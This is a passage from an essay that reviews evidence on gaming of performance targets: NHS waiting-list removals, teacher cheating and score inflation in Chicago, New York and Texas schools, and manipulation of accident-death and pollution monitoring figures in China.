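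Other think tanks shared their doubts. In the King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes*, its chief executive, Sarah Woolnough, called the shorter list "a real achievement" but said that questions remained about how far validation was driving the fall. The Health Foundation studied 20 areas that had received extra help and compared them with the rest of England. Without unreported removals, the list would have grown in both groups, according to Healthcare Management's *Think tank*. For every 100 cases on their lists, the trusts without extra help added 276.6 new pathways, completed 236.2 and removed 41.7 for other reasons, a net fall of 1.3.

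NHS England replied that it would be "completely misleading" to attribute the fall to removals, as Jacob Paul reports in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*. It credited record numbers of appointments, tests and scans, and said that such removals had dropped from 17% of the total in 2019 to 14% in 2025. Official totals for 2025–26 support the 2025 figure. Of 21.8 million pathways that left the list, 3.18 million, just under 15%, were unreported removals, according to another of Smyth's answers, *NHS* (2026).

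The comparison with 2019 shows that unreported removals long predate the current payments, but it does little to explain why the list fell. The change in the list is a small difference between very large flows in and out, so a modest rise in removals can turn growth into decline. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* calculates that extra removals accounted for only 17% of the swing from a growing list to a shrinking one, and more clinical activity for the rest. But it also calculates that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 had removals stayed at their earlier level, which means that extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall itself.

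A "completed" pathway does not always mean treatment, because the category includes patients who declined treatment, died or went back to their GP. Smyth therefore claimed more than the data can show when he told MPs in June 2026 that over 85% of removals were "a result of patient care", a statement recorded in Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists*. The following month the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) wrote that the statistics did not clearly distinguish treated patients from those removed without treatment, or identify people who later rejoined a list. It made no finding that hospitals had gamed the figures.

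The NHS met its interim waiting-time target in March 2026. About 70% of the progress since April 2025 came in the last two months before the deadline, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026). Managers working to a deadline would be expected to produce a late rush, but the government had also added £120 million for those months, so some of the late progress probably came from extra treatment.

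The list has since grown again, reaching 7.38 million in September 2026 after three consecutive monthly rises and an increase of about 270,000 in six months, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026), published the same day, reported that almost 66% of those on the list had been waiting less than 18 weeks, the best figure since September 2021. The list can grow while this percentage improves because new referrals start with short waits, so a surge of them raises the share within 18 weeks. About 2.5 million pathways had passed 18 weeks in both March and September.

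## School tests and their consequences in the United States

American state schools came under pressure over test scores much as English hospitals did over waiting times. In the early 1990s a few states, including Texas and North Carolina, began to publish each school's results and to attach rewards and penalties to them. The number of states with such a system rose from five in 1994 to 36 in 2000, according to *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016). George W. Bush, a former governor of Texas, then used the Texas system as the model for a federal law, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. AEI's *Grading the No Child Left Behind Waivers* describes it as the first mandatory national system of its type. States had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from the third grade to the eighth (roughly ages 8 to 14), publish the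 results and penalise schools where too few pupils passed. Every pupil was supposed to be proficient by 2013–14.

The consequences could also be serious for school staff. In Texas, newspapers printed local schools' ratings in full-page spreads, and head teachers told researchers that their jobs depended on the ratings. A school with the lowest rating faced an inspection that could lead to dismissals or closure.

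American schools have given researchers unusually good data for testing Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A reading and maths test does not measure science, history, art, music, creativity or self-motivation. Even in maths, it samples what a pupil might be expected to know with only a few dozen questions.

### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. The city could then close a school on probation and dismiss or reassign its staff. It also began to hold back pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who did not reach a minimum score in reading and maths.

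Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how often teachers or administrators cheated on these tests, for example by changing pupils' answers. They had every answer pupils gave between 1993 and 2000 on one reading section and three maths sections, all multiple choice. Their algorithm looks for two signs of cheating.

The first is a class whose scores jump and then fall back. Pupils of a talented teacher keep much of what they have learned, but pupils whose teacher corrected their answer sheets have learned nothing extra, so their progress the following year looks poor. Jacob and Levitt ranked all classes by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

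(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class that ranks at 0.98 for progress this year and 0.05 the next has a total of 0.98² + (1 − 0.05)² = 1.86. A class that ranks at 0.98 and then makes ordinary progress, at 0.5, has a total of 1.21, and a class that ranks at 0.5 in both years has a total of 0.5.

The second sign is a suspicious set of answer sheets. The quickest way to cheat is to change the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures:

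1. how unlikely the most unusual block of identical answers is, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in earlier and later years
2. how closely the pupils' answers agree over the whole test
3. how much that agreement varies between questions, since tampering makes it extreme on some questions and leaves it normal on the rest
4. whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score.

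Either sign can appear by chance, but in honest classes the two are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt measured this relationship among classes with only moderately unusual answer sheets, where they expected few cheats, and used it to predict how many of the most suspicious classes would show both signs without cheating. Far more classes showed both than predicted, and they took the excess as their estimate of cheating. They estimated that cheating on at least one of the four sections occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cutoffs they used.

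The true figure is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested their algorithm by altering real answer sheets. It detected fewer than 60% of cases when they changed six answers for half of a class, and 4% when they changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher, whose pupils made the same gains as the class with six changed answers, only 2% of the time. Jacob and Levitt also left out a practice that seemed to be common, teachers filling in answers that pupils had left blank.

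In 2002 the city let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision. The classes that the algorithm had rated most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average, but their gain fell to 12.6 points on the retest a few weeks later. Classes with large gains but normal answer sheets had gained 20.6 points, and their gain was 21.1 points on the retest. The city used the results to begin disciplinary action against several staff members.

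Cheating also responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it rose in low-achieving classes, which were at risk from the new rules, but not in average or strong ones. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. In classes that combined two grades, where cheating required two sets of correct answers, the rate was 65% lower. Jacob and Levitt found the response to the reforms striking because the city did not close any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat alone was apparently enough to increase cheating.

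### Regrading in New York

Teachers who altered answer sheets in Chicago were breaking the rules, but New York's own marking rules gave teachers an opportunity to inflate scores. During the 2000s, pupils there needed at least 65 out of 100 on Regents exams in each of five core subjects to earn a standard diploma. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including the essays. If a maths or science paper scored between 60 and 64, state guidelines required other teachers at the school to mark it again. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four to the final score, so a teacher who re-marked an essay generously could turn a 63 into a 67.

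Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010 and found that scores bunched heavily at the pass marks. They estimated that teachers had inflated the scores of about 6% of all core exams, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. Teachers at nearly every school inflated some scores, but the share of near misses they inflated varied from about 24% at a school near the bottom of the range to 56% at one near the top.

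The pass mark led teachers to misreport scores mainly because of its consequences for pupils, rather than for schools. Teachers inflated 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before No Child Left Behind applied, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, when schools were subject to both federal and city rating systems. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated scores no more than schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment, the city offered some schools bonuses of up to $3,000 per member of staff, partly for exam results, and teachers in those schools inflated slightly fewer scores than teachers elsewhere. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers simply wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing.

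In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores. The state banned the second marking that May. New York City later moved marking to central sites, where teachers graded papers from other schools. Some schools started in a 2012 pilot and the rest followed in 2013. The table gives the estimated share of near misses that markers raised above 65.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
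|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school marks, with second marking | 73% | 62% |
| 2011: own school marks, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012: central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4%, not distinguishable from zero | 12% |
| 2013: central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban eliminated most of the score inflation, but the rest disappeared only with outside marking. The 2012 comparison is persuasive because the pilot schools had inflated scores more than the others two years earlier, and nothing suggests that officials picked them for their honesty. No school tried outside marking without the ban, so it is unknown whether that would have been enough.

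Dee and colleagues also used the end of the practice to estimate how score inflation had affected pupils. They compared pupils who scored around the pass mark before and after the reforms, using pupils with somewhat higher scores to allow for other changes over time. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points, but cut the chance of taking the exams for an advanced diploma by about 10 points.

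Retakes can explain both effects. After the reforms, pupils near the pass mark were 27 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt, but only 11 points less likely to have passed within two years. Most of those who failed had studied again and retaken the exam, and some ended up scoring well above 65. A teacher's leniency helped pupils close to dropping out, who might have left school after failing. Pupils who would have stayed anyway lost the push to learn algebra properly before starting the next course. The gaming itself therefore did some good, unlike in the English emergency departments, where the target did good despite the gaming. Dee and colleagues could not follow these pupils into college or work, or tell whether widespread inflation had made a diploma worth less to employers.

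### Pupils near the pass mark

Supervision and outside marking do not reduce effort diversion. A system that counts passes encourages teachers to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. Suppose that each hour of extra tuition raises a pupil's score by one point, and that a teacher has three hours to spare. One pupil is 20 points below the pass mark, another is three below and a third is ten above. Spending the three hours on the second pupil adds a pass to the school's total, while spending them on either of the others adds none, although that pupil's score would also rise by three points.

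Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago by comparing scores before and after two reforms, the city's own in 1996 and No Child Left Behind in 2002. After both, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and maths. The weakest did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach infer that the level of the pass mark decides which pupils get the teachers' time. The cheats in Jacob and Levitt's study seem to have chosen pupils in a similar way, most often altering answers for those who had scored somewhat below the national average, the threshold that counted for probation.

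This is a version of the threshold effect, and changing the measure can reduce it. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends scoring schools on an index with as many performance levels as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' progress than to the level they have reached. Any pupil's improvement can then raise the school's score, but only if it shows up on the test, so the change does not help with anything the test does not cover.

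### Gains on one test but not on another

The natural independent check on test scores is a second test of the same subject that carries no stakes, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that reading and maths scores on Chicago's high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, compared both with their earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. *High Stakes in Chicago*, his account for general readers in Education Next, mentions other changes that could have produced a rise, including state policies such as smaller classes and the return of middle-class families to the city. Jacob had records of individual pupils over several years, so he could adjust for changes in who was taking the test.

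But pupils made no comparable gains on a separate, low-stakes state exam. Jacob attributes most of the rise to skills specific to the city's test and to pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education and held some back before they reached a grade in which the test counted. The shift in teaching time is effort diversion. The other two practices change which pupils take the test, or when, and can raise a school's average without anybody learning more.

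Gains on a high-stakes test may have value even when gains on a second test are smaller. The two tests may cover different material, and pupils may not try very hard on a test they know does not count. Still, Deming and colleagues cite several studies that found the same pattern elsewhere, with large gains on the high-stakes test and small or no gains on a similar low-stakes one.

Defenders of accountability can cite about ten studies, listed by Deming and colleagues and covering several states, that found gains on low-stakes tests. Overall, though, Deming and colleagues describe such gains as smaller and inconsistent across grades and subjects. Randall Reback, Jonah Rockoff and Heather Schwartz studied schools on the borderline of passing under No Child Left Behind. Each state set its own standards, so a borderline school in one state might have been certain to pass or fail in another. According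 to a summary by Columbia Business School, the study used national samples to compare borderline schools with otherwise similar ones. Teachers at borderline schools felt less secure in their jobs, and those without tenure worked longer hours in the grades that counted. The effects on low-stakes tests in reading, maths and science were neutral or positive, as were the effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning.

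In the earlier model's terms, the tasks seem to compete in some schools and help each other in others, perhaps depending on how a school chooses to raise its scores. Bellwether (2020), an education non-profit, notes that some teachers responded to the tests by drilling low-level test-taking skills at the expense of demanding academic content. Longer hours of ordinary teaching would be more likely than such drilling to improve results on any reasonable test.

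### College and earnings in Texas

Even a low-stakes test is only a stand-in for what parents and taxpayers want from schools. To study how pupils had fared by age 25, Deming and colleagues linked the school records of 887,713 pupils who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999 to state data on college and earnings.

Texas rated a high school mainly by the share of tenth-graders (aged about 16) who passed exams in reading, writing and maths. The rating depended on the school's worst result among four groups of pupils: white, black, Hispanic and poor. In over 90% of cases the worst result was in maths. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and this minimum rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. For the higher rating of "Recognized", it needed 70% at first and 80% from 1998.

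Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then calculated the chance of each rating in each year. A school with a predicted pass rate of 35%, give or take a few points, was fairly safe in 1996, when the bar was 30%. Its chances were even in 1997, and in 1998, when the bar was 40%, it would very probably fail unless it improved. Because the rising bar changed the pressure on a school, the researchers could compare year groups within the same school and separate the effect of the pressure from lasting differences between schools. As a check, they looked at schools that would have been at risk because of one group of pupils, except that the group was too small to count under the rules. They found almost no effect in those schools.

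The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on weaker pupils, meaning the 37% or so who had failed an eighth-grade exam:

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | Pressure to avoid "Low-Performing" | Pressure to reach "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
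| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

These are sizeable changes for a group in which only 10% attended a four-year college and average earnings at 25 were about $14,000. Stronger pupils were largely unaffected either way.

Deming and colleagues explain the contrast by what was easiest for each kind of school. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and about 44% of them, more than 90 pupils, had failed maths in the eighth grade. That was far too many to exclude from the results, so the school could avoid the lowest rating only by teaching better. Its pupils did take more maths, including courses beyond the level of the exam. A typical school within reach of "Recognized" was smaller and better off, with perhaps 18 such pupils in a year group of 114. Special-education pupils took the exam, but their scores did not count towards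 the rating, so reclassifying a handful of pupils could be enough. The rate at which weak pupils were newly placed in special education more than doubled. Those pupils no longer had to pass the exam to graduate. They completed less maths, and later had less education and lower pay.

Two further results support this account. The estimated harm disappears once the researchers control for special-education placement, and most of the estimated benefit disappears once they control for maths courses. Neither result is proof, because pupils who end up in special education or advanced maths may differ in other ways.

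The gains for weaker pupils appear to conflict with what Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago. One possible reason is that the Texan exam, taken in the tenth grade, tested maths at about eighth-grade level, which would have put many weak pupils within reach of a pass. The weaker group also included over a third of all pupils, not just the very weakest, so its average gains could hide some pupils who gained nothing.

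Some of the best evidence in defence of accountability comes from Texas, because it uses former pupils' earnings at age 25, which schools cannot game. Pressure to avoid the lowest rating raised those earnings by around 1% for pupils overall, about as much as having a markedly better teacher for a year. The evidence supports a minimum standard more than rewards for excellence, and it depends on how hard the rules make it to remove pupils from the count. It also compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it does not show whether Texan pupils as a whole did better than they would have without ratings.

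### Lower stakes

Pressure for change grew as the 2013–14 deadline for universal proficiency approached, and the federal government granted states waivers from parts of the law. The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced the law in 2015. States must still test pupils every year and identify their lowest-performing schools, but they have much more freedom to decide what happens to those schools. Deming and colleagues note that many states, including Texas, have also changed their ratings to account for pupils' progress and to limit exemptions for special education.

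Some states have lowered the stakes for pupils as well. In 2024 voters in Massachusetts abolished the rule that pupils must pass state tests to graduate, and New York's education department proposed to stop requiring the Regents exams for a diploma. Without that requirement, New York's teachers would have less reason to raise a pupil's score from 63 to a pass, whether or not they were marking their own pupils' papers.

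## Accident-death ceilings and pollution monitors in China

English hospitals and American schools were under pressure from elected governments, and their results also reached patients, parents and newspapers. Local leaders in China answer mainly to the officials above them. Gordon and Li write in *Provincial and Local Governments in China* that residents cannot vote local leaders out and, because of the household registration system, can seldom threaten to move away.

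Superiors judge local leaders largely by numbers. The central government sets pollution targets for each province, provincial governors sign contracts to meet them, and the provinces then set targets for their cities and counties. Leaders also compete for promotion on measures such as economic growth. Some targets work as a veto, so a leader who misses one may lose the chance of promotion however fast the local economy has grown.

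In China, an official's career can depend on figures that the official's own staff collect, and there is no opposition party and little independent local press to dispute them. But if the central government distrusts the figures, it can order every city to change its measurement methods, as it eventually did for air pollution.

### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 the government introduced "death ceilings", which set a maximum number of accidental deaths for each province. Each kind of accident had its own ceiling, and exceeding one would harm officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. In every category, far fewer totals fell just above the ceiling than just below it.

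Safer workplaces alone would not normally produce such a break. Safety measures lower the expected number of deaths, but the total in any year also depends on luck. Suppose that accidents kill one person at a time, happen independently and average 90 a year in a province with a ceiling of 100. The chance of exactly 101 deaths is 90/101, or 89%, of the chance of exactly 100. So for every 100 such provinces that finish the year exactly on the ceiling, about 89 should finish one death above it. If almost none do, somebody has probably been watching the count and adjusting it.

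Fisman and Wang call the pattern suggestive of manipulation, but it is not proof. Officials close to the ceiling in November could have shut dangerous mines until the new year, which would have saved lives and also left few totals just above the ceiling.

Fisman and Wang compared provinces and found that reported deaths fell further in those that also gave city officials safety incentives. This may well reflect safer mines and roads, since city officials are closer to them. But city officials are also better placed to hide deaths, so an independent count, such as one from hospital records, would be stronger evidence.

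The ceilings could also have caused a ratchet effect like the one in Soviet planning. Deaths in one year helped predict the next year's ceiling, so a province well below its limit had a reason to report extra deaths to keep the limit high. Fisman and Wang found no evidence of this. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors to imagine being the inspector, who can respond by making things safer or by manipulating the measure.

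### Blue-sky days

From 2000, China's main cities had to publish a daily air pollution index running from 0 to 500. The government called a day with an index below 100 a "blue-sky day", whatever the sky looked like, and counted these days when it ranked cities on their environmental performance. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automatic monitoring equipment got no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of days were blue-sky days, and the full 20 points above 85%. In between, the score was

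20 × (p − 30%) / 55%,

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Each extra blue-sky day in a year was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, until the city reached 85%. The same threshold, raised from 80% in 2007, was one of the conditions for an award as a "model city", according to Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*. Reducing the index from 101 to 99 earned as much as reducing it from 180 to 99, and reducing it from 180 to 110 earned nothing.

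*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) uses confidential daily readings from 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. It focuses on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about three-quarters of the days that missed the standard. For each city, it fits separate curves to the distribution of daily PM10 readings on either side of the blue-sky cut-off and compares their heights at the cut-off. It tests the readings rather than the index because the formula that converts concentrations into an index can itself create jumps.

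The test tries to distinguish false reports from real but short-lived improvements. Some cities temporarily closed factories to gain blue-sky days, which cleans the air and can make readings cluster below the cut-off. But nobody can control the weather or adjust a whole city's air quality to within a microgram, so the number of honest readings should fall gradually across the cut-off, even in a city that closes factories. A sudden drop there suggests that someone has altered or discarded readings.

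Ghanem and Zhang found such a drop in 61 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, and no significant drop in 50, including Shanghai. Chance alone would produce a significant drop in about five or six cities. They found nothing similar for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, so falsifying those readings would have been risky and brought no benefit.

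Officials may have done some of this without inventing any numbers. The rules allowed a city to calculate a day's average PM10 from only 12 hours of readings, so officials could blame faulty equipment and discard the worst hours. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities in the same province and found that suspicious differences were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. They suggest that manipulation was hardest to notice when the air looked clear.

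The test cannot estimate how much pollution cities concealed. It also misses any city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, since this would shift the whole distribution without creating a break.

### Automatic reporting

Some of the pressure to improve the data came from outside the government hierarchy. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, or fine particles, on Twitter. These typically showed more pollution than the official figures, and public doubts grew. The government revised its air standards in 2012 and ordered cities to connect their monitors to a national network. Local environmental bureaus had previously collected the readings and sent them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. The new network sent readings to the central government in real time and published them online every hour, and large differences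 between neighbouring stations triggered an alert.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the date of the change in each of 123 cities, which had a total of 654 stations. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. There was no reason for the air to become dirtier on the day a station joined the network, so a sudden rise in reported pollution would imply that officials had been under-reporting it.

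Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre after cities switched to the new monitoring system, equal to 35% of the average after the switch. As an independent check, Greenstone and colleagues used satellite measurements of how much particles in the air blocked sunlight. These showed no jump, and neither did readings from American diplomatic buildings in five cities. Cities could switch early, so officials might have picked a convenient date, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched on the central government's deadline. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily average, and they checked that this alone did not produce the rise.

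They could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was positive and statistically significant in 33, and more than 75 micrograms in 12. They found no bunching at the air-standard cut-offs after automation. This is good evidence that automation removed much of the misreporting, including the kind that Ghanem and Zhang's test could not detect.

Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. Their different measures may explain the disagreement. Ghanem and Zhang looked for a break at the cut-off, which indicates that a city moved borderline days across it, but stronger statistical evidence of a break does not necessarily mean a larger one. Greenstone and colleagues measured the jump in reported pollution at automation. This captures under-reporting at every level of pollution, so it is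 the better guide to how badly a city had misled its superiors.

The inaccurate pollution figures had also misled residents. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled immediately after the monitors were automated, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of the corrected figures from that of the publicity around the new system.

### Factories upstream of a river monitor

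In December 2017 the government of a Chinese city ordered the polluting factories on a list to close until readings at the city's three river monitoring stations met the national standard. The order appears in slides by He, Wang and Zhang (2018), *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*. Their full study, *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), shows how widespread such responses were.

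A river monitor samples only the water that flows past it, so its readings are affected by factories just upstream but not by those just downstream. The government chose most of the sites in the 1990s for scientific reasons such as water depth and speed. In 2003 it began to use the readings in deciding officials' promotions. Guojun He and colleagues therefore compared factories on either side of 161 monitors, assuming the two groups would have been alike if the readings had carried no consequences. Before 2003 the groups were indeed similar in productivity, employment and profits.

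From 2000 to 2007, polluting factories immediately upstream of pollution monitors discharged 52–57% less organic pollution than those immediately downstream, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break the pollution down. The upstream factories had on average one more wastewater treatment system, used less water and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Their productivity, the output they got from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, was more than 24% lower, because treatment equipment costs money without adding to production.

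Other explanations are possible for a single gap of this kind, so He and colleagues checked where and when it appeared:

| Clear productivity gap | Little or no gap |
|---|---|
| Polluting industries | Other industries |
| After 2003 | Before 2003 |
| Cities whose party secretary, the top local leader, was young enough for promotion | Cities whose party secretary was too old |
| Real monitors | Imaginary monitors 5 km up or down the river |

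By an unwritten rule, city leaders lose their chance of promotion at 57, though they keep the same powers over factories. The productivity gap was small and insignificant where the leader had reached that age, so ambition for promotion seems to explain most of the gap elsewhere. Local governments also charged upstream factories higher discharge fees, even though those factories discharged less.

This is effort diversion rather than misreporting, because the factories installed real equipment and the water at the monitor was cleaner. But people living downstream got much less protection than people living upstream, only because of where the monitor was. The gap does not show that monitoring made downstream factories dirtier, since officials may have left them alone.

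The gap was larger around automatic monitors than around those where technicians tested the water by hand, from which He and colleagues infer that officials had been manipulating the manual readings. In the model with two tasks, audits reduced false units but left the amount of real work unchanged, because each real unit still earned the same reward. Under a fixed target, however, preventing false reports increases real work. An official who must report a ten-point improvement and can no longer invent four of the points must achieve four more in reality, and the easiest place to do so is beside the monitor.

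Officials also concentrated on the pollutant with a target. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied the Yangtze, where the government judged officials on chemical oxygen demand (COD). These officials had little incentive to reduce more harmful pollutants that had no target. Strict rules in some areas also pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste affected more of the river.

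### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Air monitors produced a similar response. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) summarise their nationwide study of 2008 to 2017, which used satellite estimates of PM2.5 to include places without monitors. After the monitors were automated, pollution within 3 km of a monitor fell by 3.2% compared with unmonitored areas. Satellite heat readings suggest that industrial activity near monitors became about 10% less likely. The air there also became more humid, which is consistent with water spraying. Yang and colleagues also found 121 official documents from 72 cities that mentioned special measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic and coal.

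The difference was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation. As with the rivers, officials who could no longer change the figures seem to have cleaned up the places where they were measured. The difference was also larger in provinces where the public took little part in environmental issues, so some public pressure evidently limits gaming even where officials answer to superiors.

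Yang and colleagues found only a small and statistically insignificant fall in pollution across whole cities. But Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that monitors led officials to take more action against polluting firms and to choose their targets better, and that total pollution fell. The effect was stronger where officials had incentives to perform and little scope to manipulate data. The estimated fall was between 0.42 and 0.86 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, which is small enough that the two studies may not conflict.

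There is evidence that river monitoring benefits health. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that an automatic monitoring station reduced wastewater from upstream counties by 22%, and that deaths from digestive diseases fell by 2.26 per 10,000 people. As in the English emergency departments, people in some places can benefit from a measure that officials are also gaming.

### Interference with automatic monitors

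Automation makes it hard to change a reading after it is taken, but people can still interfere with the air that enters the instrument. In Xi'an, five defendants went on trial for blocking the samplers of an automatic station with cotton yarn, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Zheng (2018) reports in *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* that in December 2017 somebody in Shizuishan aimed a mist cannon at the air around a monitor on the roof of the environmental protection bureau, and the water ran down the building and froze.

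Spraying is on the border between the two kinds of gaming. It cleans the air, but only in the few metres that the instrument samples, so it does nothing for the city. SowetanLIVE's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (2018) reports that the environment ministry ruled that spraying counted as interference with monitoring, whether or not it noticeably changed the data.

The central government had already tried to take the monitors out of local hands at the start of 2016, when it gave six private firms contracts to run almost all of the national air stations. It paid the firms directly and spread each one's stations over several provinces so that the firms would not become too close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got round this by giving the firm that ran their monitors other business, such as supplying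 extra monitoring equipment. A city's chance of having a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points compared with its chance of having one with the other five. The starting level across all city-firm pairs was 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

After a city signed its first such contract, its stations reported 3–5% less pollution, while satellite estimates for the surrounding area did not change significantly. Satellite estimates are less precise than ground readings and could miss a clean-up of the few streets around a monitor. But local officials became less likely to penalise factories within 15 km of a station for air pollution, compared with factories further away. A genuine clean-up near the monitors would require the opposite. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the more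 polluted cities, the contracts cancelled out between 65% and 130% of the improvement that real-time monitoring had brought.

Factories can exploit automatic monitors without help from officials. River stations trigger an alarm when a pollutant's concentration passes a limit, and heavy rain lowers that concentration. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, studied daily readings from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019. After heavy rain, chemical oxygen demand fell where there was little industry upstream, as expected from dilution, but rose where there were many polluting factories. Factories did not produce more on wet days. They appear to have stored untreated waste in dry weather and released it when it rained.

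Zhao and Yuan estimate that these discharges totalled 75,000 tonnes of COD a year, equivalent to 43% of the national target for cutting industrial COD between 2016 and 2020. The practice declined sharply during month-long visits by central inspectors, then returned to its old level within a month after they left. Zhao and Yuan recommend monitoring the factories' own discharge pipes, where rain in the river would not affect the readings.

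The government has responded with tougher rules and wider monitoring. A regulation in force since January 2026 introduced penalties for falsifying environmental data or interfering with monitoring, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*. In March, the country's highest court and chief prosecutors revised the rules on who commits a crime by tampering with automatic monitors and which pollutants the offence covers, as GMT8 Press reports in *The amendment of the two regulations on judicial interpretation promote the restoration* (2026).

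Penalties discourage tampering but do not stop an official from cleaning up only near the monitor. Satellites could help, since they also cover the places between monitors. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that officials made nearly 40% fewer site inspections in 2025 but found problems more often, which the officials attribute to satellites, artificial intelligence and large-scale data analysis. This may reflect better targeting rather than better coverage, because inspectors who visit only suspicious sites will find more violations per visit.

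### Cleaner air

China's air has improved a great deal despite the gaming. In 2013 PM2.5 averaged 72 micrograms per cubic metre, and only three of the 74 cities with published real-time data met the national standard, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The national average for January to July 2026 was 1.8 micrograms, or 6.2%, lower than in the same months of 2025, as the environment minister announced in China Daily's *PM2.5 falls as China advances green goals* (2026). This implies an average of about 27 micrograms. The comparison with 2013 is rough because the 2026 figure covers only seven months and the network now includes many more cities.

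Both figures come from official monitors, but they were recorded after reporting was automated, so the large under-reporting of earlier years cannot explain the fall. Greenstone and colleagues found further evidence of the fall in satellite readings, which trended downward between 2011 and 2016 even though official PM10 figures rose in 2012 and 2013 as cities switched to automatic reporting. University of Chicago data, in slides published by Development Asia (2022), show that pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020. A fall of that size took the United States about three decades from 1970.

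The official figures may still exaggerate progress in some years. Fisman and colleagues compared ground-station readings with satellite estimates, using each city's worst reading in each month. The satellite estimates dropped around the end of 2015 and then stayed level until 2018, while the ground-station readings continued to improve.

Targets for officials also don't explain all of the fall in pollution. Qin and Chien (2026) report in *China H1 2026 Air quality review* that traffic pollution dropped steeply in the first half of 2026 as electric vehicles reduced oil use, but that PM2.5 has been falling much more slowly since 2023. In February 2026 the government tightened its air standards for the first time in 14 years, with the changes to be phased in until 2031, Caixin reported. Local leaders will therefore face stricter limits when further improvements are harder to achieve, which will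 probably make tampering and selective cleaning more tempting.

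## Disaster and terrorism protection that voters can see

Unlike Chinese city leaders, who know which figures their superiors will look at, elected governments often have no written target for protecting people from famine, floods or terrorism. They can look good without falsifying anything. But voters judge them and see only some of the results and little of the work, so effort can still drift towards what voters can see.

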